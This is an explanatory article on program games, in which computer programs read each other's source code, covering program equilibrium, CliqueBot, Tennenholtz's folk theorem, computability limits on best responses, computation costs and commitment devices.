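# Games between programs that model each other

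## Programs as players

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses the player's move. Each program receives some information about the opposing program, often its complete source code. The subject draws on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It also draws on mathematical logic, because a program that reads its opponent may have to work out what the opponent works out about it.

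Economists took up the idea in the 1980s. Preston McAfee wrote an unpublished paper on it in 1984. Howard reached the same main result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and learned of McAfee's paper only when the article was about to be printed. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the stable outcomes of such games the name "program equilibrium". Tennenholtz had in mind software agents that bid, buy and sell for their owners on the internet. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the field open-source game theory and also applies it to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws much as a program reads code.

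### Two small games

An ordinary game, in what game theorists call normal form, consists of some players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Tennenholtz's version two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, yet each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open. Opening the space is cooperating (C), and keeping it closed is defecting (D). With the row player's payoff first, the numbers are:

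| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who has written several papers on program games, describes the same game as a choice each player makes between raising their own payoff by 1 and raising the other's by 3. This gives the table above with 1 added to every entry, which doesn't change either player's preferences.

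A best response is an action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to either action, because it earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

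Matching Pennies poses a different difficulty. Two players each pick heads or tails. In the version in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), the first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins if they differ. If the loser pays the dollar, the payoffs are 1 and −1. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would have won by picking the other side.

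The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. Suppose the second player picks heads with probability q. The first player then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above one half, the first player should always pick heads, and the second player should then switch to tails. If q is below one half, the first player should always pick tails, and the second should then switch to heads. The two expected payoffs are equal only at q = 1/2, and the same calculation applies to the other player, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time.

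In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whom the opponent can read may benefit from being predictable, since an opponent who foresees cooperation might cooperate in return. In Matching Pennies, however, an opponent who foresees the player's move wins.

### From games to program games

A program is a finite text of instructions for turning an input into an output in simple steps. The standard formal version is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) notes that the many rival definitions of computation have all turned out to be equivalent, so most researchers accept that any procedure described precisely in ordinary language can be carried out by a Turing machine. A program halts on an input if it eventually stops and produces an output, which some programs never do.

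Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a computer can both execute a program as instructions and read it as a file. A program can therefore be both a player and input to another player.

Players are restricted to programs because allowing any rule for responding to the opponent's rule does not define a set of strategies. Suppose a player has n possible rules and two actions. There are then 2^n ways of responding to an opponent who uses one of the n rules. Since 2^n is always larger than n, the list leaves out some ways of responding, and adding them creates new rules that every rule must respond to. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, proves with Cantor's diagonal argument that no set of rules, finite or infinite, includes every way of responding to the rules in it. Restricting players to programs removes the problem. The possible program texts form a single fixed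 list, each text is a valid input to every other, and no player can use a way of responding that no text expresses.

The definition of the game itself is short. Take a base game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a set of admissible programs. Player 1 submits p1 and player 2 submits p2. Write p1(p2) for the output of p1 when its input is the text of p2. Player i then receives

u_i(p1(p2), p2(p1)),

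where u_i is player i's payoff function in the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. For player 1 the condition is that, for every admissible program q,

u_1(p1(p2), p2(p1)) ≥ u_1(q(p2), p2(q)),

and likewise for player 2. The replacement q appears twice on the right-hand side, and nearly everything of interest in the subject comes from that. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma a player who switches to defection can count on the other's action staying put. In the program game the switch also changes the text that the opponent reads, and the opponent's action may change with it.

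Critch and colleagues start with the two simplest programs, CooperateBot and DefectBot, which ignore their input and output C and D respectively. When they meet, the outcome is (C, D), so CooperateBot's player gets −1 and DefectBot's player gets 3. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, because nothing an opponent submits will change DefectBot's output, and the best reply to defection is defection. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that each Nash equilibrium of the base game in which players don't randomize remains an equilibrium between programs that always play their equilibrium actions. Access to source code adds further equilibria, some of them cooperative. The oldest example is a pair of CliqueBots, programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

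A game needs an action from every player, so its rules must deal with programs that never halt. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs in which every member halts against every other member and against itself. Rubinstein lets programs run forever but assigns each player a default action for that case, and notes that the usual description of a game omits this detail. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows either requiring programs to halt or assigning a default action, which could be defection. The rules must also cover randomness. In Tennenholtz's language, a program can output a probability for each action, and the payoffs are then averages.

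### A program that contains its own text

Many useful instructions for a program game refer to the program's own code. To follow the instruction "Find out what the opponent does against me", a program must feed its own text to the opponent's program, so it needs access to that text. It cannot store a full copy inside itself because, as Rubinstein points out, the whole program always has more symbols than any text written within it.

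The remedy is to store part of the program once and use it twice, a technique known as quining. The program consists of instructions A followed by the text of A in quotation marks. When the computer runs A, it writes out the quoted text twice, first without the quotation marks and then with them, which produces the complete program. Howard published a working example in BASIC that checks whether another program is identical to it. It has 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a closing END line. It compares the stored lines with the other program's first 18 lines, then puts the word DATA in front of each and compares them with the next 18. It checks the END line separately.

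Kleene's second recursion theorem makes the technique general. For any program F that takes two inputs, there is a program e that behaves on every input x as F behaves on the pair (e, x). One can therefore write F as if it will receive the finished program's code as an extra input, and the theorem guarantees a program that behaves the same way without needing that input. Fallenstein and colleagues add that the same method lets two programs each contain the other's code. Most authors skip the construction and assume that a program can read its own code. Oesterheld notes that this makes no difference to the results.

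### Numbers on foreheads

Game theory normally assumes that players are rational and know each other to be rational, without specifying how a rational player reaches a decision. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) proposed a more concrete model, in which the players are Turing machines that exchange Gödel numbers before play begins. A machine's Gödel number is a whole number that encodes its full description, which anyone can recover from the number. Howard and Rubinstein both describe the players as having their numbers written on their foreheads. Howard interprets the exchange as replacing a vague assumption, that each player knows the other to be rational, with an exact one, that each knows the other's algorithm.

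The obvious way for a program to use its opponent's code is to run it. This is possible for any single program, because a universal machine can reproduce what any other machine does from its description. Consider a program that runs its opponent with the program's own code as input, waits for the answer, and copies it. No defector takes advantage of this program, because it defects too. Against CooperateBot it obtains C and plays C, and both players get 2. Against DefectBot it obtains D and plays D, and both get 0.

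If both players submit the copying program, no run ever outputs an action. To choose an action, p1 runs p2 with p1 as input. That run begins by running p1 with p2 as input, and that copy of p1 begins by running p2 again. Each run waits for the one inside it, and the chain never ends, so faster computers would not help. Howard therefore requires every program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps. The programmer must still decide what the program does when time runs out, because two copying programs will always run out of time.

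The instruction to copy the opponent is also incomplete because, as Rubinstein objects, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" fixes no action when both players follow it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rule. In Matching Pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to differ, no pair of definite actions satisfies both players' aims, which underlies the impossibility results for computable players. Binmore concluded, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, that a machine cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

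Howard also points out that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that ran its opponent only to play the best response to the predicted action would defect whatever it learned, so it might as well be DefectBot. Reading code can support cooperation only when a program responds to something other than a fixed action, such as how the opponent's action depends on the program it faces.

### What a program receives

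Duclaux and colleagues treat the exchange of complete code as one end of a scale. In their model, each program receives a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be. A transparency map fixes which belief a program receives for each program the opponent could submit. Under full transparency, the map always gives probability 1 to the program actually submitted, which is equivalent to handing over the exact code. If the map gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the belief carries no information about the opponent's choice, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. Partial transparency covers the cases in between. In their examples from AI, someone may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its parameters, or the only information two AI agents have about each other may be that they derive from the same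 base model.

A belief in this sense is a list of programs with a probability beside each, and it doesn't imply that the program has a mind. To predict an opponent that acts on a belief, a program must take into account that belief as well as the opponent's code. Suppose program B cooperates when its belief gives CooperateBot a probability of at least 0.5, and defects otherwise. B cooperates if that probability is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.3, so another program, A, can't predict B's move from B's code alone. A also has to work out which belief B receives when A is its opponent, and then what B does with that belief, which is all it means for one program to model another's belief about it.

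The same need arises among people. Rubinstein imagines an opponent who insists on the better outcome only against players who seem weak. A player's sensible reply then depends on how they believe the opponent has judged their character. Under full transparency, what the opponent can conclude from the player's code replaces probabilities about the opponent's judgment, but the reasoning is still circular. Critch and colleagues describe each agent as analysing the other while the other analyses it.

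Researchers have found several ways to avoid the endless loop of programs simulating each other. A program can compare the opponent's code with its own, or search for a proof of what the opponent will do. It can run the opponent's code with a random chance of stopping at each level of simulation. It can also assign probabilities to the opponent's possible programs and actions. The most idealised version of this last approach uses a device called a reflective oracle.

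## What computable players cannot predict

Whether a program game has an equilibrium depends on which programs the players may submit and what those programs can compute. Matching Pennies is the simplest test, because a player who predicts the other's choice wins.

### Matching Pennies between two programs

Players 1 and 2 submit programs P and Q, each of which reads the other's code, always halts, and outputs heads or tails without using randomness. Player 1 wins if the outputs match, and player 2 wins if they differ, so one player loses however thoroughly the programs analyse each other.

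The loser could have won with another program. If player 2 lost, it could have used a program Q* that checks whether its input is the text of P. If it is, Q* runs P on the text of Q* and outputs the opposite of P's answer. On any other input, Q* outputs tails. Q* always halts because P does, and it beats P. If player 1 lost, a similar program could recognise Q, run it and copy its answer. So no pair of deterministic programs that always halt is an equilibrium. This is a diagonal argument, like the one Wärneryd used, in which an opponent defeats a program meant to cope with every opponent by running that program and doing the opposite.

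The result changes if programs may run forever, because the winner then depends on which choice the rules assign to a program that doesn't halt. The ordinary game has no such rule. Suppose the rules assign heads. Player 1 can then submit a program that runs its opponent and copies the answer. If the opponent halts, the choices match. If the opponent runs forever, so does the copying program, and both players get heads. Player 1 wins against everything, so the copying program paired with any program is an equilibrium. If the default were heads for player 1 and tails for player 2, player 2 could win every time by running the opponent and outputting the opposite.

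Although the problem seems to come from programs waiting on each other, a halting oracle would not solve it if both players' programs could use the oracle. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts on a given input, which no program can do in general. The diagonal argument still works because Q* can run P step by step, pass P's queries to the oracle, and reverse P's final answer. The oracle doesn't help predict such programs because it only answers queries about programs that don't use it. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use the first one, but not programs that use the stronger oracle itself.

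Even an oracle cannot always give true and definite answers about the programs that consult it. Suppose P asks what Q will play and plays the same, while Q asks what P will play and plays the opposite. If both answers were true, the two choices would have to be both the same and different. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by randomizing its answers in such cases.

### Machines that play a best response to every opponent

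In Binmore's model, Turing machines exchange Gödel numbers before they play. One can require a rational machine to play a best response to the opposing machine's action, whichever machine it faces. Anderlini proved in 1990 that no Turing machine always does this, even if all the machines considered are economic optimizers.

The impossibility doesn't affect every game. DefectBot meets the condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting is the best response to anything. A less obvious example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose a or b and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose a, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, and if both choose b, the payoffs are reversed. Let b be the default action for machines that never halt. The copying program, which runs its opponent and plays the same action, always plays a best response. It matches any opponent that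 halts, and if the opponent doesn't halt, both players get b. The same idea works in any two-player game whose default actions form a Nash equilibrium. Each player can run the opponent and play the best response to its action. If the run never ends, both players get their default actions, which are best responses to each other.

The following game, again with b as both players' default action, has no such machine for player 1, who chooses the row:

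| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1's best response to a is a, and the best response to b is c. For any machine player 1 uses, player 2 can use a machine that runs it and reacts to its choice. Player 2's machine chooses b if player 1's chooses a, and a if player 1's chooses c, so player 1 has the wrong action in both cases. If player 1's machine never halts, neither does player 2's, and player 1 gets b when c would have been better. Choosing b deliberately doesn't help, since a always gives player 1 a higher payoff.

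Player 2's machine in this argument plays b against a, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2 when playing a would give 3. Excluding opponents that play against their own interests like this therefore seems reasonable. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning 1992) excludes them and also restricts the games. In its model, the two agents' algorithms are common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. An algorithm can then act rationally within a natural class of solvable games against opponents who also use rational algorithms, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

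Canning found many other combinations of games and opposing algorithms on which rational play is possible. Each combination requires its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them. Similarly, no modal agent (a program that acts on what it can prove about its opponent) does best against every other modal agent.

Anderlini's and Canning's results are compatible because Canning assumes that the opponent is rational. A machine that had to check this from the opponent's code would face the problem behind Anderlini's theorems, which Anderlini interprets as showing that it is impossible to always decide whether a player is rational.

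### Existence and computation

A Nash equilibrium requires less than a best response to every possible opponent, so three questions remain, and they have different answers: whether a game has an equilibrium, whether a program can compute the equilibrium probabilities, and whether a program can find a best response.

Nash's theorem guarantees that every ordinary finite game has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, but it doesn't establish whether the probabilities are computable. A real number is computable if some Turing machine, given n, outputs an approximation to it with an error below 2^−n. Halpern and Pass (2014) prove in *Algorithmic Rationality* that a finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium with computable probabilities, provided the payoffs don't depend on how much computation the players use.

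Their argument treats the unknown probabilities as variables. In a two-player game, let x_a be the probability that player 1 plays a, and y_b the probability that player 2 plays b. The probabilities must be at least 0 and add up to 1 for each player. For player 1, every alternative action a′ must satisfy

Σ_a Σ_b x_a y_b u_1(a, b) ≥ Σ_b y_b u_1(a′, b),

and player 2 has matching conditions. These are finitely many polynomial inequalities whose coefficients are computable, and Nash's theorem guarantees that some real numbers satisfy them. The remaining step uses the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which concerns real closed fields. These are ordered number systems in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. If one such system contains another, and the coefficients come from the smaller one, then a solution in the larger system guarantees a solution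 in the smaller. The real numbers and the computable numbers are both real closed fields, so some equilibrium has computable probabilities.

A program must also be able to act with those probabilities, using only fair coin tosses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each move should have probability 1/3. The program can divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into three equal intervals, for rock, paper and scissors in that order, and use successive tosses as the binary digits of a number. If the first two digits are 00, the number is at most 1/4, which is in the first interval, so the program plays rock. If they are 01, the number is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the move could be rock or paper, and the program tosses again. After n tosses, the program is still undecided with probability 2/2^n. It stops with probability 1, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough.

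The proof shows that a suitable program exists for each game but doesn't give a general way to find it. Prasad (2009) proves in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* that no algorithm can compute an equilibrium for every finite game. Even when a game's equilibria are computable, a player's best-response function may not be.

Matching Pennies illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a program chooses for player 1 by reading increasingly accurate approximations to q, the probability that the opponent plays heads. The best response changes from tails to heads as q rises past 1/2. If q is exactly 1/2, either action will do, but the program must stop reading at some point and choose. Say it chooses heads after establishing that q is within 0.001 of 1/2. The same approximations are consistent with q = 0.4995, where tails is better. No amount of extra precision removes the problem,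 although the error is small, since the expected payoff at that q is −0.001 for heads and 0.001 for tails. Consistent with this, Prasad finds that approximate equilibria and responses with some error are computable.

Games with infinitely many actions are harder still. *Computability of Nash Equilibrium* proves that no algorithm can decide whether a given pair of actions is an equilibrium in two-player games where each player has a countable infinity of actions and computable payoffs.

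### Repeated games without a computable best response

In an infinitely repeated game, the players play the same base game round after round. A strategy determines the next action from the history so far, and it is computable if a Turing machine can carry it out.

Much of the earlier work on such games used finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and no tape. Nachbar and Zame point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every strategy an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find it. But they show that in a large class of repeated games where later payoffs count for less, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Turing machine can play a strategy to which no Turing machine can play a best response.

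Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, identify exactly which games have this property when players care only about their average payoff in the long run,

lim inf (1/T) Σ_{t=1}^{T} u_i(round t) as T → ∞.

The lim inf is the lower limit of the averages, which exists even if the averages never settle down. Suppose player 1 has at least two actions. Player 2 then has a computable strategy to which player 1 has a best response, but no computable one, exactly when

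max_{a_1, a_2} u_1(a_1, a_2) > min_{a_2} max_{a_1} u_1(a_1, a_2).

The left side is the highest payoff player 1 can get in the base game. The right side is player 1's minimax value when player 2 doesn't randomize. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they are 3 and 0, so the condition holds. In Matching Pennies both are 1, because player 1 can match any choice that is known in advance. If the two sides are equal, player 1 can run player 2's strategy to find the next action and play the best response, which yields the highest possible payoff in every round.

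One of their constructions produces a Nash equilibrium. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, it starts from a familiar arrangement in which both players cooperate, and each defects forever if the other ever defects. Both average 2, and a player who deviates averages at most 0 from then on. Dargaj and Simonsen turn rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on into tests. In round 2^t, player 1's action counts as an answer about program number t in a fixed list of all programs, when that program receives the number t as input:

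- If the program halts with output 0, the correct answer is C.
- If it halts with any other output, the correct answer is D.
- If it never halts, both answers are acceptable.

Player 2's strategy runs the programs a little further in each round and compares any new results with player 1's old answers, since waiting for a program to halt could take forever. As soon as it finds a wrong answer, it defects forever. Suppose player 1 answers wrongly about program 5 in round 32, and program 5 halts after a million steps. Player 2 discovers the mistake just after round one million and defects from then on. A Turing machine can carry out this strategy because each round requires only a finite amount of work.

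Player 1 does best by cooperating outside the tests and answering every test correctly. Only about log₂ T of the first T rounds are tests, so they don't affect the long-run average, which is 2. Any wrong answer eventually brings the average down to 0 or less.

Suppose a program could play a best response for player 1. Then a second program, S, could take a number t, play the two strategies against each other up to round 2^t, and output 1 if player 1 answers C and 0 if player 1 answers D. S always halts, and it appears in the list as program k. If S outputs 0 on input k, player 1 answered D, but the correct answer about program k is C. If S outputs 1, player 1 answered C, but the correct answer is D. Player 1 therefore answers wrongly in round 2^k, so the first program does not play a best response. The contradiction has the same form as in Matching Pennies, with the program's own number in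 place of the opponent's code. The game thus has an equilibrium in which one strategy is computable and the other isn't.

How much a computable player loses depends on how it values future payoffs. With discounting, a program can try every sequence of its own actions over a long but finite stretch, run the opponent's strategy against each, and choose the best. If the stretch is long enough, the remaining rounds are worth so little that the loss can be made arbitrarily small. This method fails with long-run averages because no finite stretch of rounds affects the payoff. Dargaj and Simonsen cite a result by Fortnow and Whang, who found a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that is quick to compute but has no computable response that is even approximately optimal. These results assume that player 1 knows player 2's program from the start. Further impossibility results apply to players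 who must learn it during play.

### Charging for computation

The results so far assume that programs can compute for as long as they like at no cost. Halpern and Pass show why this matters with a game in which a player receives a random odd n-digit binary number and may say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining earns $1. Under ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer however large n is, but for large enough n, computing the answer costs more than the extra dollar it earns.

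Their Bayesian machine games include this bill in the payoffs. Such a game specifies the players, the set of machines they may choose from, and a probability distribution over types, where a player's type is the private information that the player's machine receives as input. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine, given its input and the random bits it reads. The number can stand for running time, memory or the size of the program. Player i's payoff is then

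u_i(t, a, c),

where t lists the types, a the actions and c the complexities of all the machines. A player may therefore care about being faster than an opponent as well as about the cost of computing. Unlike the players in a program game, these machines don't read each other's code.

A very small penalty for randomizing can leave a game with no equilibrium. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2018) take rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and subtract ε from the payoff of any player who randomizes. Before the penalty, a randomizing player's expected payoff is an average of what the individual moves would get against the opponent, so at least one of those moves does at least as well as the mixture. Always playing that move avoids the penalty, so nobody randomizes in equilibrium. But if neither player randomizes,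 at least one of them can do better by switching to the move that beats the other's, so no pair of machines is an equilibrium, however small ε is.

Halpern and Pass also describe a version that charges for computation steps after the first 10,000, whether or not the program randomizes. A program that uses at most T coin tosses gives each move a probability of the form m/2^T, which is never exactly 1/3. Playing each move with probability exactly 1/3 therefore sometimes takes more than 10,000 steps, while a deterministic best response always takes few, so this game has no equilibrium either.

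The practical effect is smaller than this suggests. If both players randomize evenly at a charge of ε, neither can gain more than ε by switching, so their strategies form an ε-equilibrium. In the version with free steps, a program can toss coins up to the limit and play rock if it is still undecided. This is so close to even randomization that an opponent gains almost nothing by exploiting it.

Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium must exist when randomizing does not lower a player's payoff, even if other computation does. The players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines and have a finite set of types, with computable payoffs and type probabilities. They may randomize over the machines in any computable way, and the only computation that affects their payoffs is that of the machines selected. Each machine can then be treated as a single action in an ordinary finite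 game whose payoffs already account for the computation. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, and the argument from polynomial inequalities shows that it has one a program can carry out.

Costs can create equilibria too. Halpern and Pass consider a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated N times. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator −5. Without costs, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last action. Against another tit-for-tat player, it could do better only by defecting in the final round, which would gain 2. To do that, a machine must count the rounds, which takes memory. If payoffs are multiplied by a factor δ each round, with δ between 0.5 and 1, the final defection is worth 2δ^N. Whenever the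 memory costs at least that much and N is more than 2, two tit-for-tat machines are an equilibrium. With 100 rounds and δ = 0.9, a memory cost of 0.0001 is enough.

### Fixed limits on time and size

The rules can limit computation time instead of lowering a player's payoff for using it. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018) allow each player's machine at most T steps, and generating a random bit takes at least one step. The players first play Matching Pennies. Then each machine uses its remaining steps to print as many characters as it can, and the player whose machine prints more gets a bonus of 1.

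A machine that tosses a coin in the first stage has fewer steps left for printing. Its player can replace the coin with a built-in choice that does at least as well against the opponent, and use the saved step to print another character. If neither machine tosses a coin, whoever loses at Matching Pennies can switch to the winning choice. One of the players can therefore always gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. It also has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. The result still holds if the rules limit the machines' size, which leaves only finitely many of them. Nash's theorem assumes that players can mix their available strategies without restriction, so it doesn't apply here, where mixing uses up steps.

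Halpern, Pass and Reichman have a second result for players whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. In the nth game both players face about log n puzzles of increasing difficulty, and whoever solves more of them earns more. The puzzles use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Solving the ith puzzle by trying every possibility takes roughly n^i steps. Any polynomial-time machine can therefore reliably solve only a limited number of puzzles, and a machine whose time limit is a higher power of n can solve one more.

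The contest is like a game in which the player who names the larger whole number wins, so every choice loses to a bigger one. If sufficiently secure one-way functions exist, no pair of polynomial-time machines is an equilibrium, or even an ε-equilibrium for any fixed ε. Without the time limit, the game has an easy equilibrium in which both players solve everything. Halpern and colleagues see a similar arms race among Bitcoin miners, who keep buying more sophisticated hardware to solve cryptographic puzzles.

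*Program equilibria and complexity* (Vartiainen, 2007) adds a cost for complexity to games between machines that read each other's code. Each player submits a finite automaton, which reads an encoded description of the opposing automaton one symbol at a time and takes the action attached to the state it ends in. The player receives the payoff from the base game minus a cost that never falls as the automaton's number of states grows. Players may choose their automaton at random, but the opponent's automaton reads the one selected, so this doesn't conceal the player's action as a coin toss during play would.

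If there is no penalty for using more states, Matching Pennies has no program equilibrium in this model. Vartiainen shows that for any finite list of opposing automata, some automaton beats them all. Even if a player chooses at random among infinitely many automata, finitely many of them account for, say, 99 percent of the probability. An automaton that beats all of those earns at least 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on average. Each player could therefore get a payoff as close to 1 as desired by choosing an automaton suited to the other's probabilities. In an equilibrium both players would have to get at least that much, which is impossible because one player's gain is the other's loss.

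An equilibrium exists again if the cost of an automaton grows without limit as its size increases. Automata beyond some size then cost more than they could win, so only finitely many are worth considering, and Nash's theorem applies to those. Vartiainen also states, without proof, two results for costs that shrink towards zero. In Matching Pennies, both players' equilibrium payoffs approach −1. The game only transfers the stakes from one player to the other, so the loss must come from the cost of larger automata. In a game where both players get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise, each player's payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium approaches 1. Low costs for reading code thus help players who want to coordinate, while players with opposed interests spend what they could have won on trying to outread each other.

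## Programs that compare source code

The simplest thing a program can do with its opponent's code is check whether that code matches its own. This check always finishes because it compares two finite texts without running either.

### CliqueBot

CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In Tennenholtz's small programming language, an action is a pair of probabilities, for C and D in that order, and CliqueBot takes three lines:

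```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0);
ELSE DO(0,1);
STOP;
```

P1 and P2 stand for the texts that players 1 and 2 submit. The first line compares them symbol by symbol and cooperates with probability 1 if they are identical. The second line defects otherwise, and the third ends the program. Both players can submit the same text, since the comparison gives the same result for each.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits any other program, player 2's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, even if the other program analyses CliqueBot in depth or cooperates with it. Player 1 then gets 0 for defecting or −1 for cooperating, both less than 2. The same is true for player 2, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

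CliqueBot is also unexploitable, because the only program it cooperates with cooperates in return. It defects against CooperateBot, which earns its player 3.

McAfee and Howard each found this equilibrium in the 1980s, and Rubinstein's book also describes machines that recognize a particular opponent. Tennenholtz gave the program the form above to give "I will cooperate if you will cooperate" an exact meaning. Rubinstein's objection to such rules doesn't apply here, because CliqueBot compares texts instead of actions, and both texts are fixed before either program acts.

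### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The same comparison supports many other outcomes, in any finite game. Player 1's minimax value is

v_1 = min_{σ_2} max_{a_1} u_1(a_1, σ_2),

where σ_2 ranges over player 2's mixed strategies. It is 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where player 2 can always defect. It is also 0 in Matching Pennies, where player 2 can toss a fair coin.

By the theorem, a pair of payoffs (w_1, w_2) in a two-player game comes from some program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by randomizing independently and each gets at least their minimax value. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, after similar ones about repeated games. In repeated games, the threat of punishment in later rounds keeps players to an agreement. In a program game, one round is enough because a program can detect a deviation in the other's code before acting.

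To prove that such payoffs are reachable, let σ_1 and σ_2 be the strategies that produce them. Let π_1 be a strategy with which player 1 holds player 2 to v_2, and π_2 one with which player 2 holds player 1 to v_1. Both players submit the same text, which looks up the number i of the player it is acting for and follows two instructions:

- If the other program's text differs from this one, play π_i.
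- Otherwise, play σ_i.

Two copies of the program play σ_1 and σ_2, so the players get w_1 and w_2. If player 1 submits a different text, player 2's program plays π_2. By the definition of π_2, player 1 then gets at most v_1, which is at most w_1. Player 1 therefore can't gain by deviating, and neither can player 2.

Player 1's new program can read π_2 in the opponent's code, but that doesn't help, because the code contains only the probabilities. The random draw comes after the programs have read each other, unlike in Vartiainen's model.

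Tennenholtz's published proof omits the other direction, which is short. A player can always submit a program that ignores the opponent's text and plays the mixed strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. In a two-player game, that guarantee equals the player's minimax value by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so no equilibrium can give the player less.

With more than two players, the agreed program contains a punishment for each possible deviator. It compares every player's text with its own, and if one differs, the others jointly punish that player.

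Equilibrium payoffs can be quite uneven. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let σ_1 choose C and D with probability 1/2 each, let σ_2 always choose C, and let both punishments be D. Player 1 then expects (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and player 2 expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Player 2 would get 1.5 by defecting if player 1 kept mixing. But to defect, player 2 must submit a program with different source code, and player 1's program then plays D, so player 2 gets 0.

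Player 1 could demand more. If σ_1 defects with probability p, the payoffs are 2 + p and 2 − 3p, and player 2 still has no reason to deviate as long as p is at most 2/3. The theorem doesn't determine which of these divisions the players will reach. If one player submits the program for an equal split and the other submits the one for 2.5 and 0.5, the texts differ, so both programs punish and both players get 0.

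### Sharing a coin toss

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that players can produce by randomizing independently, not those that require correlated play, in which both players base their actions on a shared random event. In this Prisoner's Dilemma the restriction excludes no payoffs. A player's expected payoff is three times the opponent's probability of cooperating minus the player's own, so it depends only on the two separate probabilities.

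The restriction does matter in a game from Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*:

| | fight | relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minimax value is 2. If both fight with probability p, independently, each expects

2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p²,

which is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 3.125. A shared coin toss that decides who fights and who relinquishes would give each player 5 on average.

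Kalai and colleagues show how the players can get 5 without an outside coin. Their players submit commitment devices instead of programs. A device can be anything that fixes an action for each device the opponent might choose. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs choose between flexible and tough lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards tough ones. Two flexible lawyers are an equilibrium for the same reason that two CliqueBots are.

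A device responds to the opposing device, not to the action it chooses, because rules that respond to each other's actions can contradict each other. For example, if two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises.

To share a coin toss, each player attaches a random number, 1 or 2, to their device. If the numbers match, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If they differ, the roles are reversed. As long as one player chooses each number with equal probability, the numbers match with probability 1/2 whatever the other does, so neither player can bias the result. If a player refuses the arrangement, their opponent fights and the player who refused gets at most 2. With a finer lottery, the same method reaches every correlated payoff that gives both players at least their minimax value. Players can also choose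 an action without committing.

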